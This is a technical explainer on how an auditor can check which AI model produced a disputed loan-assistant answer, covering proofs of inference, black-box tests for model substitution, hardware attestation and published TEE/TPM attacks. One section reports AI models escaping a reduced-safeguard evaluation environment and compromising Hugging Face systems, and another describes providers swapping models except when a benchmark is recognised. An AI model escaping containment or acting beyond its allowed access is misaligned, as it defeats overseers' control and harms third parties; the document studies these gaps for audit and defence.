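Until recently, this took too much computation to be practical. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* still called such proofs infeasible for large models. On 2 November, Anthropic published FlashProve, a prototype that it tested on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion parameters. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), an earlier system called VerInf needed 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens of the same model. FlashProve handles about 110 tokens a second on one H100,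 so 1,000 tokens take about nine seconds.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that a proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 MB and takes about 17 seconds to check on 24 processor threads. Producing the proof takes roughly 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as ordinary inference. Anthropic also cautions that the paper, the formally verified protocol and the running code may not match exactly.

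FlashProve wouldn't suit the bank's case. It handles at most 1,024 tokens, too few for a typical loan file, and supports only mixture-of-experts models, which use part of their network for each token. It also proves an integer version of the model with greedy decoding, because the proofs require exact arithmetic. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 stored replies from ordinary floating-point software matched the integer model's top choice at every position. An honest bank that served the usual floating-point version in March therefore probably couldn't prove its answer in June.

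*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system closer to the bank's needs. It proves a complete reply, including the random choices and the point at which the model stopped, and is meant for auditors of open-weight models. For an integer version of Qwen2.5-32B, a proof over 4,096 tokens cost 6.4 cents and took 92.5 seconds on one GPU, 41 to 50 times as long as the inference. Checking the proof took 19 seconds on one processor core. Under Solberg's assumptions, the probability of accepting a false proof is at most 2^−103.

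At that rate, proofs for 10,000 answers would cost $640 and occupy a GPU for almost 11 days, and that is for a model less than half the size of version 3. But if the bank had served the integer version and archived the inputs and seeds, it could produce a proof in June for the disputed answer alone. An auditor with a suitable GPU might not need even that proof, because rerunning the integer model gives exactly the same answer at about a fiftieth of the cost. The proof is more useful to the applicant's lawyer, who has no such GPU.

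Sable also has drawbacks. The integer model's top choice matched the original's at only 86.3% of positions, so the bank would be deploying a noticeably different model and should test it separately. The proofs aren't zero-knowledge, and one that covers a batch of requests reveals all their prompts to whoever checks it, so the bank would have to prove each applicant's request separately.

Two other proposals try to avoid some of these drawbacks. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, claims proofs for ordinary serving software with random sampling, but part of the paper's secrecy argument is unfinished, and its headline time of 450 seconds is for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) commits to every intermediate value but reveals only those along a path through the network. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the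 commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full proof by the older zkLLM system. The faster method doesn't give an auditor certainty, because a check of a few values can miss a change elsewhere.

### Testing an API from the outside

If the bank had rented its model through another company's API, the auditor might have only the returned texts. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) examines how a provider could hide a model swap, for example by swapping the model for only some requests or by using the promised model when it recognises a benchmark. To make this harder, *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test whose queries don't follow a recognisable pattern. The test compares the API's answers with those of an authentic copy that the auditor runs.

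The difficulty is that honest providers also differ, because they choose their own temperatures and standing instructions. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to allow for this. The auditor runs each returned answer through the claimed model and measures how surprising every token is, given the text before it. The score for an answer is

**z = (total surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation**

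The auditor then finds the temperature that centres the whole batch's scores on zero, which accounts for most of the differences between honest providers. An answer from another model tends to remain surprising at any temperature. The test counts the answers with z above 3 and raises an alarm if there are more of them than honest configurations of the model would produce.

In *API-TAIL*, the test's false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9% on the 26 endpoints that the study treats as honest. When a cheaper model answered one in ten of 200 requests, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. The API charges were under 16 cents. Zhu and colleagues' test detected nothing at the same substitution rate after *API-TAIL* calibrated it for the same range of honest providers, but that comparison comes from the paper that proposes the rival test.

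The weak results matter most for the bank, because they concern an older release of the same model. When a quarter of the answers came from the previous Qwen release under the provider's usual settings, the test caught 98% of cases with one deployment of that release and 7% with another. The bank's case is very similar, since a week of version 2 in March is 23% of the month. The test needs only prompts and texts, so the auditor could apply it to archived March answers, but a pass would be weak evidence that version 2 never ran.

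The test also requires the claimed model's weights, so only the provider could run it on a closed model such as Claude. The auditor would then have to rely on a zero-knowledge proof or the provider's own attestation.

| | Re-running with a known seed | Proof of inference | Black-box test |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the checker needs | Weights, a GPU, inputs and seeds | The proof and a trusted commitment to the weights | Prompts, answers and the claimed model's weights |
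| Cost | One pass over each sampled answer | 41 to 94 times ordinary inference in the two main systems | Under 16 cents and 2 to 8 GPU-minutes for 200 requests |
| Reported errors | Near-perfect detection of 4-bit models within 300 tokens; weaker across GPU types | 2^−103 for Sable, if the software is free of faults | Up to 6.9% false alarms; detects 0 to 100% of cases at 10% substitution |
| Claim 5 | Helps to rule out a typed answer | Rules out a typed answer, if it covers every token | No support |
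| Claim 7 | Supports it for the sampled answers | Supports it for the integer model | Supports it weakly, for a batch |

None of these methods supports claims 1 to 4 or claim 6, because they check a calculation and not the machine, the connection or the archive. They don't settle claim 8 either, because a proof can show that version 3 correctly computed "unstable" even though that output was a mistake about the translator.

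### Would runtime evidence have helped at Hugging Face?

A bad output has more direct consequences when an AI agent can act on it. In July 2026, during an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation with some safeguards deliberately reduced, AI models escaped their test environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OPAQUE cited the incident in August when it promoted TRACE, arguing that written policies and sandbox settings do not by themselves prove which controls stayed in force or what a system did. Its chief executive, Aaron Fulkerson, said of future AI systems that we can "control what they're allowed to do and prove what they actually did".

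Fulkerson's sentence combines proof and control, which different software has to provide. A TRACE record can help with proof, but control comes from whatever blocks the action. Suppose an evaluation like OpenAI's had produced a flawless record, with the policy hash matching the approved policy and the measurement matching the approved software. Both would still match if the agents exploited a weakness in the approved environment. Safeguards that the company had deliberately reduced would also count as correctly configured.

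The framework from Spina and colleagues includes a network filter that blocks unapproved connections. The filter could stop some such actions, and attestation can show that the machine loaded it. An operator can also withhold credentials from a machine that fails its checks. But an agent that misbehaves inside approved software doesn't change the measurements, so the machine would keep its PASS unless separate monitoring detected the behaviour.

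Hugging Face or a regulator could have used the record afterwards to check which safeguards were on without relying on OpenAI's account, provided that the recorder was beyond the agents' reach and covered every route they could use. OPAQUE is right that a policy document can't provide this evidence, and it doesn't claim in its statement that TRACE would have stopped the agents. But the incident is a better argument for stronger containment than for TRACE, because the harm came from what the agents were able to do.

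### Which system did the tester test?

Attestation is most useful for claim 8 when someone has tested the assistant's behaviour. Suppose an outside firm gave it 500 pairs of invented applications in February. The two applicants in each pair had the same yearly income, but one was salaried and the other freelance. The assistant called the freelancer's income unstable in 90 pairs and the salaried applicant's in 10. This result is directly relevant to the translator's complaint only if the bank was still running the same system on 4 March.

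Ordinarily, neither the tester nor a red team can know whether the assistant has changed since it was tested. The bank could say that it fixed the problem on 1 March. If the February results had been good, it could have changed the assistant the next day and kept citing them. According to Infobae, Anthropic lists four uses for FlashProve. The first is closing this gap, and another is helping regulators who require companies to serve only approved models.

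With attestation, the firm can put the configuration hash from the previous section in its test report, and the auditor can compare it with the hash in the signed record of 4 March. If they match, the February results apply to the March assistant, apart from any differences in the documents it retrieved. If they don't, the separate hashes show what changed.

The auditor can also rebuild the March system from archived files, using the hashes to confirm that each file is the right one. The auditor can then test the complaint by submitting two versions of an application a hundred times each, with the same yearly income paid monthly in one and quarterly in the other, and comparing how often the assistant writes "unstable" for each. This comparison doesn't require an exact copy of the 4 March answer, which rounding and random sampling might prevent.

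## Can an operator who holds the hardware forge the evidence?

The hashes the auditor uses to rebuild the March system are only as reliable as the keys that signed them, and those keys are in a server the bank owns. The bank's technicians can open the case, replace parts and attach equipment with no outsider watching.

Most confidential computing products are designed to protect a rented virtual machine from the cloud provider's software and staff, not from an operator who holds the hardware. The customer relies on the provider's site security to keep attackers away from the hardware. Spina and colleagues assume a malicious host with full control of the hypervisor, operating system, network and disks, but leave chip probing and similar physical attacks to the cloud provider's security staff. Their framework also covers servers on a company's own premises, where there is no cloud provider,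 so at the bank the party under audit would be responsible for site security.

### Stolen data and stolen keys

A technician who finds a way to read the assistant's protected memory might learn what the applicant earns, but reading the memory doesn't alone change anything the hardware signs. To produce false evidence that passes verification, the bank would need a signing key or some control over what the hardware measures.

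| What the bank obtains | What it could fake |
|---|---|
| Protected data that contains no keys | Nothing |
| The recorder's signing key | Records, including the disputed answer |
| Control over the measurements that reach the TPM or TEE | Quotes or reports from that server, for as long as the control lasts |
| The hardware's attestation key | Quotes or reports with any measurements, on any computer |

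The recorder's key is protected data, so an attack that only reads memory can expose it and undermine claim 5, that the recorded output came from the session. Such an attack wouldn't let the bank forge a quote.

If the bank controlled the measurements, it wouldn't need the attestation key, because genuine hardware would sign the false values. A separate TPM chip is exposed to this because it receives measurements over wires on the motherboard and can't check which component sent them. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) lists interference with the connection to the chip among the attacks on servers whose host software the verifier doesn't trust.

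### What researchers have broken

Researchers have achieved all of these results on commercial products. The best-known attacks on TPMs are TPM-FAIL and faulTPM. Four newer attacks target TEEs, including SGX, Intel's older TEE for individual programs.

| Attack | Product | Access needed | Equipment | What the attacker gained | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPM-FAIL (2019) | Intel's firmware TPM and a chip from STMicroelectronics | Software only | None | Private signing keys | Updates |
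| faulTPM (2023) | AMD's firmware TPM | A few hours with the machine | About $200 | All the TPM's secrets | Physical attacks usually out of scope |
| BadRAM (2024) | AMD SEV-SNP | Brief physical access | About $10 | False reports from a genuine processor | Firmware update |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 memory | Brief physical access | About $50 | Protected data on Intel, false reports on AMD | Out of scope |
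| WireTap (2025) | Intel SGX with DDR4 memory | Physical access | Under $1,000 | An Intel attestation key | Out of scope |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 memory | Physical access and control of the operating system | Under $1,000 | An Intel attestation key; on AMD, a program's signing key | Out of scope |

The bank would have every kind of access in the table and could easily afford the equipment. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built their attack set-up from second-hand parts for less than $1,000, and they conclude that hobbyists could do the same. They note that earlier work put the cost of such a set-up at around $170,000.

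The TEE.fail results differ between Intel and AMD, although news reports tend to list the affected products together. The Hacker News (2025) quotes the researchers as saying that they extracted keys from both Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, "including in some cases secret attestation keys". According to Chuang and colleagues, the attestation key came from Intel machines, and they could use it to sign any SGX or TDX report they liked. On AMD, they extracted a signing key that a program was using inside a protected virtual machine. At the bank, an attacker could use the AMD result to forge the recorder's signature and the Intel result to forge the processor's.

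The researchers presented a genuine NVIDIA attestation from another computer as their own, without extracting a key from an NVIDIA GPU, and then ran GPU workloads with no TEE protection. This worked because verifying which machine the GPU is in depends on the processor's report. If someone can forge that report, a valid GPU report shows only that a genuine GPU exists somewhere.

Chuang and colleagues also tested BuilderNet, a service that assembles blocks of transactions for the Ethereum blockchain and uses TDX so that users needn't trust the companies running the machines. They showed that an operator could extract the service's secrets and trade ahead of its users without detection. The bank's situation is similar, because the party with a motive to cheat also holds the hardware.

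AMD and Intel don't plan to fix the problem in current processors. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) confirms that the attack exposed encrypted data, and states that physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Intel told the researchers that updating the microcode, a processor's internal software, can't repair the memory encryption. The vendors' position matches their documentation and is reasonable for a cloud customer who trusts the provider's physical security. But the vendors never guaranteed that the hardware would protect against its owner, so an auditor who cites it for that purpose has no such guarantee to rely on.

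Some attacks don't require opening the case. Rezabek and colleagues cite several that a malicious hypervisor can carry out against protected virtual machines, including TDXdown and Heckler. Vendors generally treat these as faults to correct, so firmware updates matter more for these attacks than for physical ones.

### Firmware versions and revocation lists

A verifier can reject evidence from a machine with old firmware. Spina and colleagues require a minimum version, which also stops an operator from returning to firmware with a known fault. This check would have helped against BadRAM once AMD had released its update.

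The signing key usually depends on the firmware version, as AMD's chip-specific key does. Rezabek and colleagues describe a similar dependence for Intel's certification key. Someone who stole the key for version 7 therefore couldn't normally use it to sign a report for version 8. This protection would fail if the same attack also worked on version 8, or if it exposed the deeper secret from which the processor derives both keys.

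A version check would not have helped against TEE.fail, because the researchers took their key from a machine with "UpToDate" status, the best that Intel's attestation service gives. A machine can have this status when its owner has installed the available updates, even if someone has published an attack on it.

Revocation lists have a similar gap. According to Intel's *DCAP ECDSA Orientation*, the company supplies verifiers with certificates, revocation lists and information about firmware versions. Intel can revoke the certificate for a stolen key if it learns of the theft, but a bank that had extracted its own server's key probably wouldn't report it. If a vendor considers the attack out of scope, it may not revoke anything. The auditor should check the list, but shouldn't treat a certificate's absence from it as proof that the key is safe.

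The bank could take an Intel signing key from a spare machine and use it to sign reports about a server that didn't exist, without touching its production server. To prevent this, Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting reports only from specific processors known to be in secure places. Intel's certificate for a signing key contains an identifier for the processor, and a forger can't change it without invalidating Intel's signature. If an outside party recorded the production server's identifier in January, the auditor could reject a report signed with the spare machine's key, and the bank would have to compromise the production server itself.

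### Proving that a machine is in a data centre

The bank could give up physical control by moving the assistant to a cloud provider. The auditor would then want proof that the machine described in the evidence was in the provider's building. In October 2025, Rezabek and colleagues proposed a method for proving this, called data centre execution assurance, which combines evidence from a TEE and a TPM.

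Their stronger version is for a customer who rents a whole physical server and runs protected virtual machines on it:

1. When the server starts, an Intel feature called Trusted Execution Technology measures the host software, including the hypervisor and the virtual TPM, into registers 17 and 18 of the physical TPM.
2. The virtual TPM creates an attestation key that works only while those registers hold the approved values.
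3. The physical TPM signs a hash of that key. The cloud provider has issued a certificate for the physical TPM, which identifies it as part of the provider's data centre.
4. The protected virtual machine puts a hash of the same key in its Intel-signed report.
5. The verifier checks both certificate chains, the nonces and the two hashes. It also checks that the virtual TPM's registers agree with the ones in the Intel report.

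If an operator ran the virtual machine in a private laboratory and relayed TPM quotes from the cloud, a mismatch should appear in the key hashes or the registers. Two servers with the same software have the same register values, so the verifier needs the provider's certificate and the processor's identifier to identify the machine.

In the simpler version, the provider runs the hypervisor and the virtual TPM, and the verifier compares the two sets of registers. Rezabek and colleagues acknowledge that this version is weaker because it depends more on the provider's conduct than on hardware.

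They built a prototype on Google Cloud with Intel TDX and report low overhead. The method doesn't yet work with AMD SEV-SNP, whose report has no extendable registers. They also give a formal proof that an attacker who controls the host software can't fake the location. The proof depends on several assumptions:

- The provider doesn't tamper with its own machines and issues TPM certificates only for machines in its data centres.
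- Nobody tampered with the server before it arrived, and the provider erases its sensitive keys when it leaves.
- The processor and the TPM are genuine, and nobody can forge their signatures.
- The attacker has no physical access.

The economic argument for trusting the provider is that it would lose more in reputation and future business by physically attacking a customer than it could gain. This seems plausible for a large cloud company hosting one bank's loan assistant, but it would be less convincing if the provider were the bank's own subsidiary.

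After TEE.fail, it is harder to assume that signatures can't be forged. Someone with an Intel key from a machine elsewhere could sign a report containing the key hash and register values of a genuine cloud server, and steps 1 to 4 would look correct. The verifier can catch this by also checking that the processor's identifier belongs to the provider. This is easy for Google because, according to Flashbots, it has a public registry where anyone can look up the identifier from a TDX quote to check whether the machine is Google's.

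#### Ownership certificates

Intel has a simpler scheme, the Platform Ownership Endorsement. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) defines it as a signed statement that a machine with a certain identifier belongs to a named owner. The verifier compares that identifier with the one in the attestation evidence.

An endorsement that names a cloud provider could reassure the June auditor, but one that names the bank would only confirm that the bank had custody of the machine. The auditor also has to check who signed the endorsement, because the signer can be someone other than the machine's owner.

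These endorsements can become outdated. Intel's software makes them valid for five years by default, and the draft has no way to revoke one directly. Bronk and colleagues recommend a factory reset when a machine changes hands, because the reset gives it a new identifier that doesn't match the old endorsement. If a provider received an endorsement for a server in June 2026 and sold the server in June 2028 without resetting it, the new owner could run it in a garage and the endorsement would still name the provider until June 2031.

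Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, warn that a dishonest data centre operator could remove an endorsed machine and keep producing valid evidence. They find that both the endorsement and data centre execution assurance give only a snapshot and depend on the provider's inventory. The endorsement also doesn't cover the hypervisor, which the stronger version of data centre execution assurance measures. For a disputed session, the auditor should therefore ask the provider when the server arrived, whether anyone moved it, and who had access to it at the time.

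### Seals and site visits

If the bank keeps the server, the provider's certificate in step 3 has no obvious substitute, because the bank would be certifying itself. Rezabek and colleagues suggest that an independent authority could vouch for hardware on a company's premises, using attestation together with tamper-evident enclosures and intrusion records. They mention this in a sentence and don't develop it. At the bank, it might work like this:

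1. In January, an outside inspector opens the server, photographs the circuit boards, and records the identifiers of the TPM, processor, GPUs and memory modules.
2. The inspector closes the case with numbered seals and takes the records away.
3. A sensor in the case reports any opening to an outside service.
4. If a part fails, a technician opens the case with the inspector present, and the inspector fits new seals.
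5. In June, the inspector compares the seals and parts with the January records.

The seals need to be in place before March. An inspector who opens an unsealed server in June might miss earlier tampering, because the bank could have removed the equipment months before. Surprise visits have the same weakness. Suppose extracting a key takes one day, and the inspector visits on 12 random days a year. The chance that a visit falls on that day is 12/365, or 3.3%, and the bank could use the key for months afterward.

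A broken seal shows somebody may have opened the case, but not what they did. The auditor should ask for an explanation before suspecting forgery. An intact seal is weaker evidence if the bank could have bought an identical one, so the inspector should use seals that are hard to copy and keep photographs of them.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), considers a much stronger opponent, a state determined to hide what it does with thousands of AI chips. It lists tamper-proof server enclosures as still needing research. The bank doesn't have a state's resources, so good commercial seals may be enough, but an auditor shouldn't describe them as tamper-proof.

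Baker and colleagues also propose interviews and whistleblower programmes, which need little new technology and would suit the bank too. Someone has to open the server to tamper with it, and the work is usually scheduled by someone, so the auditor can interview the data centre staff separately and compare their accounts with the door records. If the staff report no tampering, that doesn't prove much, since one administrator with a key to the room might have acted alone.

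### The March bundle after a disclosure in May

Suppose the bank's TPM runs as firmware on the server's main processor. On 12 May, researchers publish an attack on that processor family that lets an owner with a few hours of physical access extract all the TPM's keys. The vendor releases an update on 1 June, the bank installs it, and the auditor arrives two weeks later.

Nothing in the bundle has changed. The signatures are valid, the certificates lead to the manufacturer, and the March attestation result is still "affirming", so an auditor who only repeats the March checks would miss the problem.

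The update doesn't help with the March quote either, because it protects only quotes the TPM makes afterwards. The auditor should look up the TPM's firmware version in the March quote, confirm that the attack works on that version, and find out whether it exposes data, measurements or keys. This attack exposes keys, including the endorsement key. Repeating credential activation in June therefore no longer proves anything, since software with a copy of that key could answer the challenge without the TPM.

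| Claim | Evidence that the disclosure weakens | Evidence that doesn't depend on the TPM |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The device is genuine | The quote and credential activation | The inspector's records from January |
| 2. It booted the stated software | The quote and the register values | Little, apart from the bank's change records |
| 3 and 4. The named workload handled the session | The link from the certificate to an approved machine | The officer's saved handshake, which shows that someone with the certificate's key took part |
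| 5. The output came from that session | The link from the recorder's key to approved software | The outside log, which dates the record |
| 6. No record is missing | The TPM's signed counter readings | An outside count of the officers' questions |
| 7. The server loaded version 3 with the approved settings | The signed hashes of the weights and settings | A second run of version 3 on the archived input |
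| 8. The output was correct and lawful | Nothing | The applicant's accounts and the law |

The bundle's remaining value depends mostly on what the bank deposited with an outside party in March. If that party received the quote's hash on 4 March, the bank could have forged the quote only by extracting the key at least 69 days before the researchers published the attack, and before anyone had disputed the answer. If the bank deposited nothing, it could have extracted the key in late May and written a new quote using the nonce it had received in March.

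On Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale, the disclosure lowers the bundle from grade 3 to grade 2 if the bank made the March deposit. If the bank didn't, the bundle drops to grade 1, the same grade as the bank's ordinary log.

The auditor can estimate how much the quote is still worth. Before looking at it, suppose the auditor thinks the odds are 4 to 1 that the server ran approved software. A server with approved software would almost certainly produce a valid quote, so the odds afterwards are

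**odds after = odds before ÷ chance of a valid quote if the software was not approved**

| Situation | Chance of a valid quote from unapproved software | Odds that the software was approved |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows of an attack | 1 in 10,000 | 40,000 to 1 |
| Attack published in May, quote deposited in March | 1 in 200 | 800 to 1 |
| Attack published in May, no deposit | 1 in 4 | 16 to 1 |

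The chances in the middle column are guesses, but the deposit would have a large effect under any reasonable choice of numbers. Even without a deposit, the quote is some evidence, because a bank that had run unapproved software might not have had the skill or the nerve to forge it.

The rule that the auditor fixed before looking at the records determines whether 800 to 1 is enough for "supported". If the rule requires evidence that the bank could not have forged, claims 1 and 2 become undecidable after 12 May, however unlikely a forgery is. They remain supported if it requires protection only against later changes. A sensible rule would state in advance what happens when researchers break the hardware, since otherwise the bank and the applicant will each argue for the version that suits them.

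The outside appraisal service should reappraise the affected bundles in its archive when a vendor or research group publishes an attack, without waiting for a dispute. It can find them by indexing the archive by processor model and firmware version. If it had done this on 13 May, it could have asked the bank to preserve the server for inspection before the June update changed it.

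## Whom must the auditor still trust?

An organisation that legitimately holds a signing key can still sign something false, by mistake or on purpose, and the auditor's signature checks will pass. The bank's bundle depends on six kinds of signer, and one organisation can act as several of them.

| Signer | What a false statement could let pass | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | A software imitation with a genuine certificate | An inspection that finds no such server |
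| Cloud provider | Unapproved software on a machine whose virtual TPM reports approved measurements | A report that the processor signs itself |
| Verifier | A failed quote with an "affirming" result | A second verifier, if someone kept the quote |
| Author of the reference values | The test build without a filter, listed as approved | A review of the program behind the hash |
| SPIFFE certificate authority | Another program under the name credit/assistant | An outside copy of the registration entries |
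| Log operator | A record from May with a date in March | Log roots that witnesses saved in March |

A false certificate from the chip maker would be the hardest to detect. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) considers a manufacturer that colludes with a spy agency to produce valid attestations for a fake TEE. The agency could then add the fake TEE to a network, possibly undetected, though it might not be able to read the memory of genuine TEEs. Intel or AMD would seem to have little reason to do this over one loan, but the possibility deserves more weight in an audit of a government's own AI system.

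A cloud provider's power to fake measurements depends on the technology it rents out. According to Google Cloud's *Remote attestation overview*, Google controls both the virtual TPM and the firmware that starts the measuring on virtual machines with AMD's older SEV technology. Google could therefore make any software on such a machine look approved. With Intel TDX, the processor holds the measurements, so Google would need Intel's help or an attack on the hardware to do the same.

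The auditor needs the original evidence to check a verifier's work. Google Cloud describes two ways to deliver it. In the passport model, the server sends its evidence to a verifier and shows the signed result to whoever asks. In the background-check model, the server gives the evidence to the relying party, which chooses the verifier. If the bank archived only results, the June auditor has to accept the bank's choice of verifier.

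Spina and colleagues propose publishing every verdict in a transparency log, so that customers can detect when a service suppresses or replaces verdicts meant for them. The log wouldn't expose a verifier that sends the same false PASS to both the customer and the log.

### The bank's name for the bank's program

The bank is one of the six signers because it runs the trust domain bank.example. If an administrator registers the test build as credit/assistant, SPIRE will correctly issue it a certificate, and the signature will pass every check. In effect, the bank will have signed the same claim it had already made to the auditor, that this is its credit assistant.

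This is not a problem for traffic between services in one deployment, the setting for which Spina and colleagues consider SPIFFE most suitable. The bank's customer database only has to check whether the bank regards the caller as its assistant, and the bank is the right authority on that. But the auditor wants to know whether the bank is telling the truth.

An outside certificate authority could sign the bank's root certificate, but it would vouch only for the bank's right to issue names. The name would be independent evidence only if someone outside the bank ran the SPIRE server and approved the registration entries. Sending an outsider every change to the entries as it happens would be easier, and would at least expose the 11:00 change.

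### A match with the bank's own list

Reference values raise the same problem. If an outside verifier compares the safety filter with a hash that the bank supplied, a match proves only that the server ran the file the bank listed. The comparison would expose an engineer who changed the filter without updating the list, but it doesn't show that anyone outside the bank has approved the filter.

Most attestation designs assume that whoever writes the reference values is honest. *Attestable Audit* (2026) treats that person as the adversary, a developer who may present forged, stale or mismatched values, certificates and code. At the bank, a forged value might be the hash of a program that wasn't built from the source code the reviewer read. A stale value might belong to an old version of the filter, with a fault the bank has since fixed. A mismatched set might combine a review of one filter with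 the hash of another.

Spina and colleagues have the platform vendor write the approved values for the kernel, operating system and monitoring software, while the customer writes those for its own applications. The verifier must be able to tell the two sets apart, for example by their signing keys, so that a customer can't override the vendor's values. A dishonest bank administrator therefore couldn't approve a modified kernel. But the administrator could still approve a modified assistant or filter, because the bank writes those values, and if the bank compiled its own kernel, it might write both sets.

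### Trust anchors and stances

Spina and colleagues also classify evidence by the organisations that stand between the hardware and the relying party. They distinguish three types of trust anchor:

- **Silicon-rooted (Type A).** The certificates lead directly to the hardware maker's root key, and no online service takes part in the verification.
- **Provider-mediated (Type B).** The path includes a cloud provider's credential or verification service, so the relying party trusts the provider as well as the hardware maker.
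- **Vendor-service-mediated (Type C).** The hardware maker runs a service that issues the certificate or a signed token, so the relying party trusts it as a service operator as well as a manufacturer.

One machine can combine several types of evidence, and the operator must disclose the type of each piece. The relying party then declares which types it accepts. A Provider-Inclusive party accepts all three, and a Provider-Independent party accepts only silicon-rooted evidence. A Provider-Limited party chooses which services to accept, and might accept the cloud provider's but not the chip maker's. The machine collects the same evidence regardless of which types the party accepts.

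The framework's default is Provider-Inclusive for a company that rents cloud machines, Provider-Limited for an application's operator, and Provider-Independent for end users, who didn't choose the provider. It sets no default for an auditor. The table applies the types to the bank's own server and to a machine rented from Google:

| Arrangement and evidence | Whom the auditor trusts for the signature | Type |
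|---|---|---|
| Own server: TPM quote, after the auditor repeats credential activation | TPM manufacturer | Silicon-rooted |
| Own server: TPM quote, with a key certificate from an independent appraisal service | TPM manufacturer and the service | None fits exactly |
| Rented, Intel TDX: quote that the auditor checks directly | Intel | Silicon-rooted |
| Rented, Intel TDX: token from Google's verifier | Intel and Google | Provider-mediated |
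| Rented, Intel TDX: token from Intel's verifier | Intel, in both roles | Vendor-service-mediated |
| Rented, AMD SEV-SNP: launch report | AMD | Silicon-rooted |
| Rented, AMD SEV-SNP: later measurements in Google's virtual TPM | Google | Provider-mediated |

On the AMD machine, a Provider-Independent auditor could accept the launch report but would have to reject the evidence about the filter, which loads later. The Intel machine avoids this problem if the later measurements, including the filter's, go into the processor's own registers.

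The types describe only the path of the signature. On both rented machines, the processor measures the virtual firmware, but Google signs the reference value that the measurement should match. An auditor who checks Intel's certificates directly must therefore still trust Google for that value.

"Provider-Independent" evidence can also depend on the bank. On the bank's own server, an auditor who rejects every cloud and vendor service must still trust the bank for the SPIFFE name, the filter's hash and the lock on the server room. For this dispute, provider-mediated evidence from Google would probably be better than silicon-rooted evidence from a machine in the bank's basement, so Spina and colleagues are right not to rank the types.

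### Outside verifiers

Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* says customers can use Google's verifier instead of running their own "if your trust model allows it". According to Google Cloud, this service maintains its own reference values and appraisal policies. For customers who use it, Google would be the host, the verifier and a source of the reference values. Google Cloud acknowledges that customers in highly regulated industries may require attestation by a third party.

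Intel Trust Authority is one third-party verifier. Intel (2025) announced in April that it could verify workloads in Confidential Space, a Google service for protected computing, which would separate the verifier from the host. The verifier would then be independent of Google, but Intel would be judging evidence from its own processors. The service can also get the reference values for Google's firmware from Google and update them automatically.

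By default, Intel issues a signed token whether or not the machine passed, so the recipient has to check in the token which policies the evidence matched and which it failed. The requester can set an option that withholds the token unless every specified policy matches. An older version of the policy system, described in Intel's *Attestation policies* (2024), also let customers add their own claims to the token. A bank using that version could have obtained an Intel-signed token containing the words "filter on", even though Intel hadn't checked the filter.

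The policy's author therefore matters as much as the signer. Secret Network Foundation (2026) announced in May that SecretVM, a hosting product from SCRT Labs, would provide Intel tokens by default. It describes Intel as having "no operational stake in the workload", but the default policy that Intel applies comes from the SecretVM side. Operators can add further policies, and the machine returns a token for each. A bank on this platform could add a policy written by its auditor, and the resulting token would be much better evidence than the default one.

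The bank might not be able to get this service for its own server. Intel has supported physical TPMs since November 2024, provided that its service certifies the attestation key. But when Intel made the service free for customers of Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud and IBM Cloud in June 2025, it said it didn't currently support customers elsewhere. Intel nevertheless advertises in its documentation that companies can move workloads from their own premises to several clouds under one policy, so the bank should confirm with Intel that its server is supported before relying on the service.

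On 23 June 2026, after a year of work with Google Cloud, DigiCert announced plans to attest workloads and machines there as a "neutral third-party root of trust" (DigiCert, 2026). DigiCert doesn't make the processors or rent out the machines, so it has a better claim to neutrality than Intel or Google. However, the announcement doesn't specify which measurements DigiCert will check or who will set the reference values. DigiCert presents the service as a complement to Google's attestation, but an auditor would gain little if DigiCert only countersigned Google's results. An auditor should therefore ask whether DigiCert can reach a different verdict from Google on the same evidence.

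### Hashes that outsiders can explain

An outside verifier can compare hashes without knowing what the programs do. In a reproducible build, anyone who compiles the same source code with the same tools gets an identical file, so a reviewer could read the filter's source, compile it and confirm that the resulting file's hash matches the one in the March quote.

Yarom, Sasse and Karame (2026), in *They don't care about this*, examined 115 TEE deployments and found that 91% weren't reproducible. In 80% of the deployments, the operators didn't provide source code, a reference build to compare with, or either one. Some technical causes are easy to fix. For example, if the compiler writes the time into the file, two builds of the same code have different hashes. Yarom and colleagues consider reproducibility harder to achieve when several organisations contribute to a project and none controls the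 whole build environment.

A bank whose filter is a Python script has an easier task, because the file the server measures is the source code. The bank could show it to the reviewer confidentially, since publishing a filter's rules might help applicants evade them. The rest of the container image would still need a reproducible build.

Yarom and colleagues argue that only reproducible builds can guarantee the link from measurement to source. *Kettle* (2026) instead proposes compiling the program once inside a protected virtual machine. The processor then signs a report containing the hash of a document that records the program's origin. In an optional mode, the bank could check the virtual machine before sending its source encrypted, so the machine's operator couldn't read it. *Attestable Audit* also runs the audit in a TEE, so outsiders can learn whether proprietary code has a certain property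 without seeing the code.

With both designs, the auditor no longer has to trust the bank's build but must trust the software that does the building or auditing. *Attestable Audit* acknowledges that unless outsiders can inspect this software themselves, they must trust whoever supplies its reference values. *Kettle* allows this inspection for its virtual machine by making the image reproducible and publishing its measurement.

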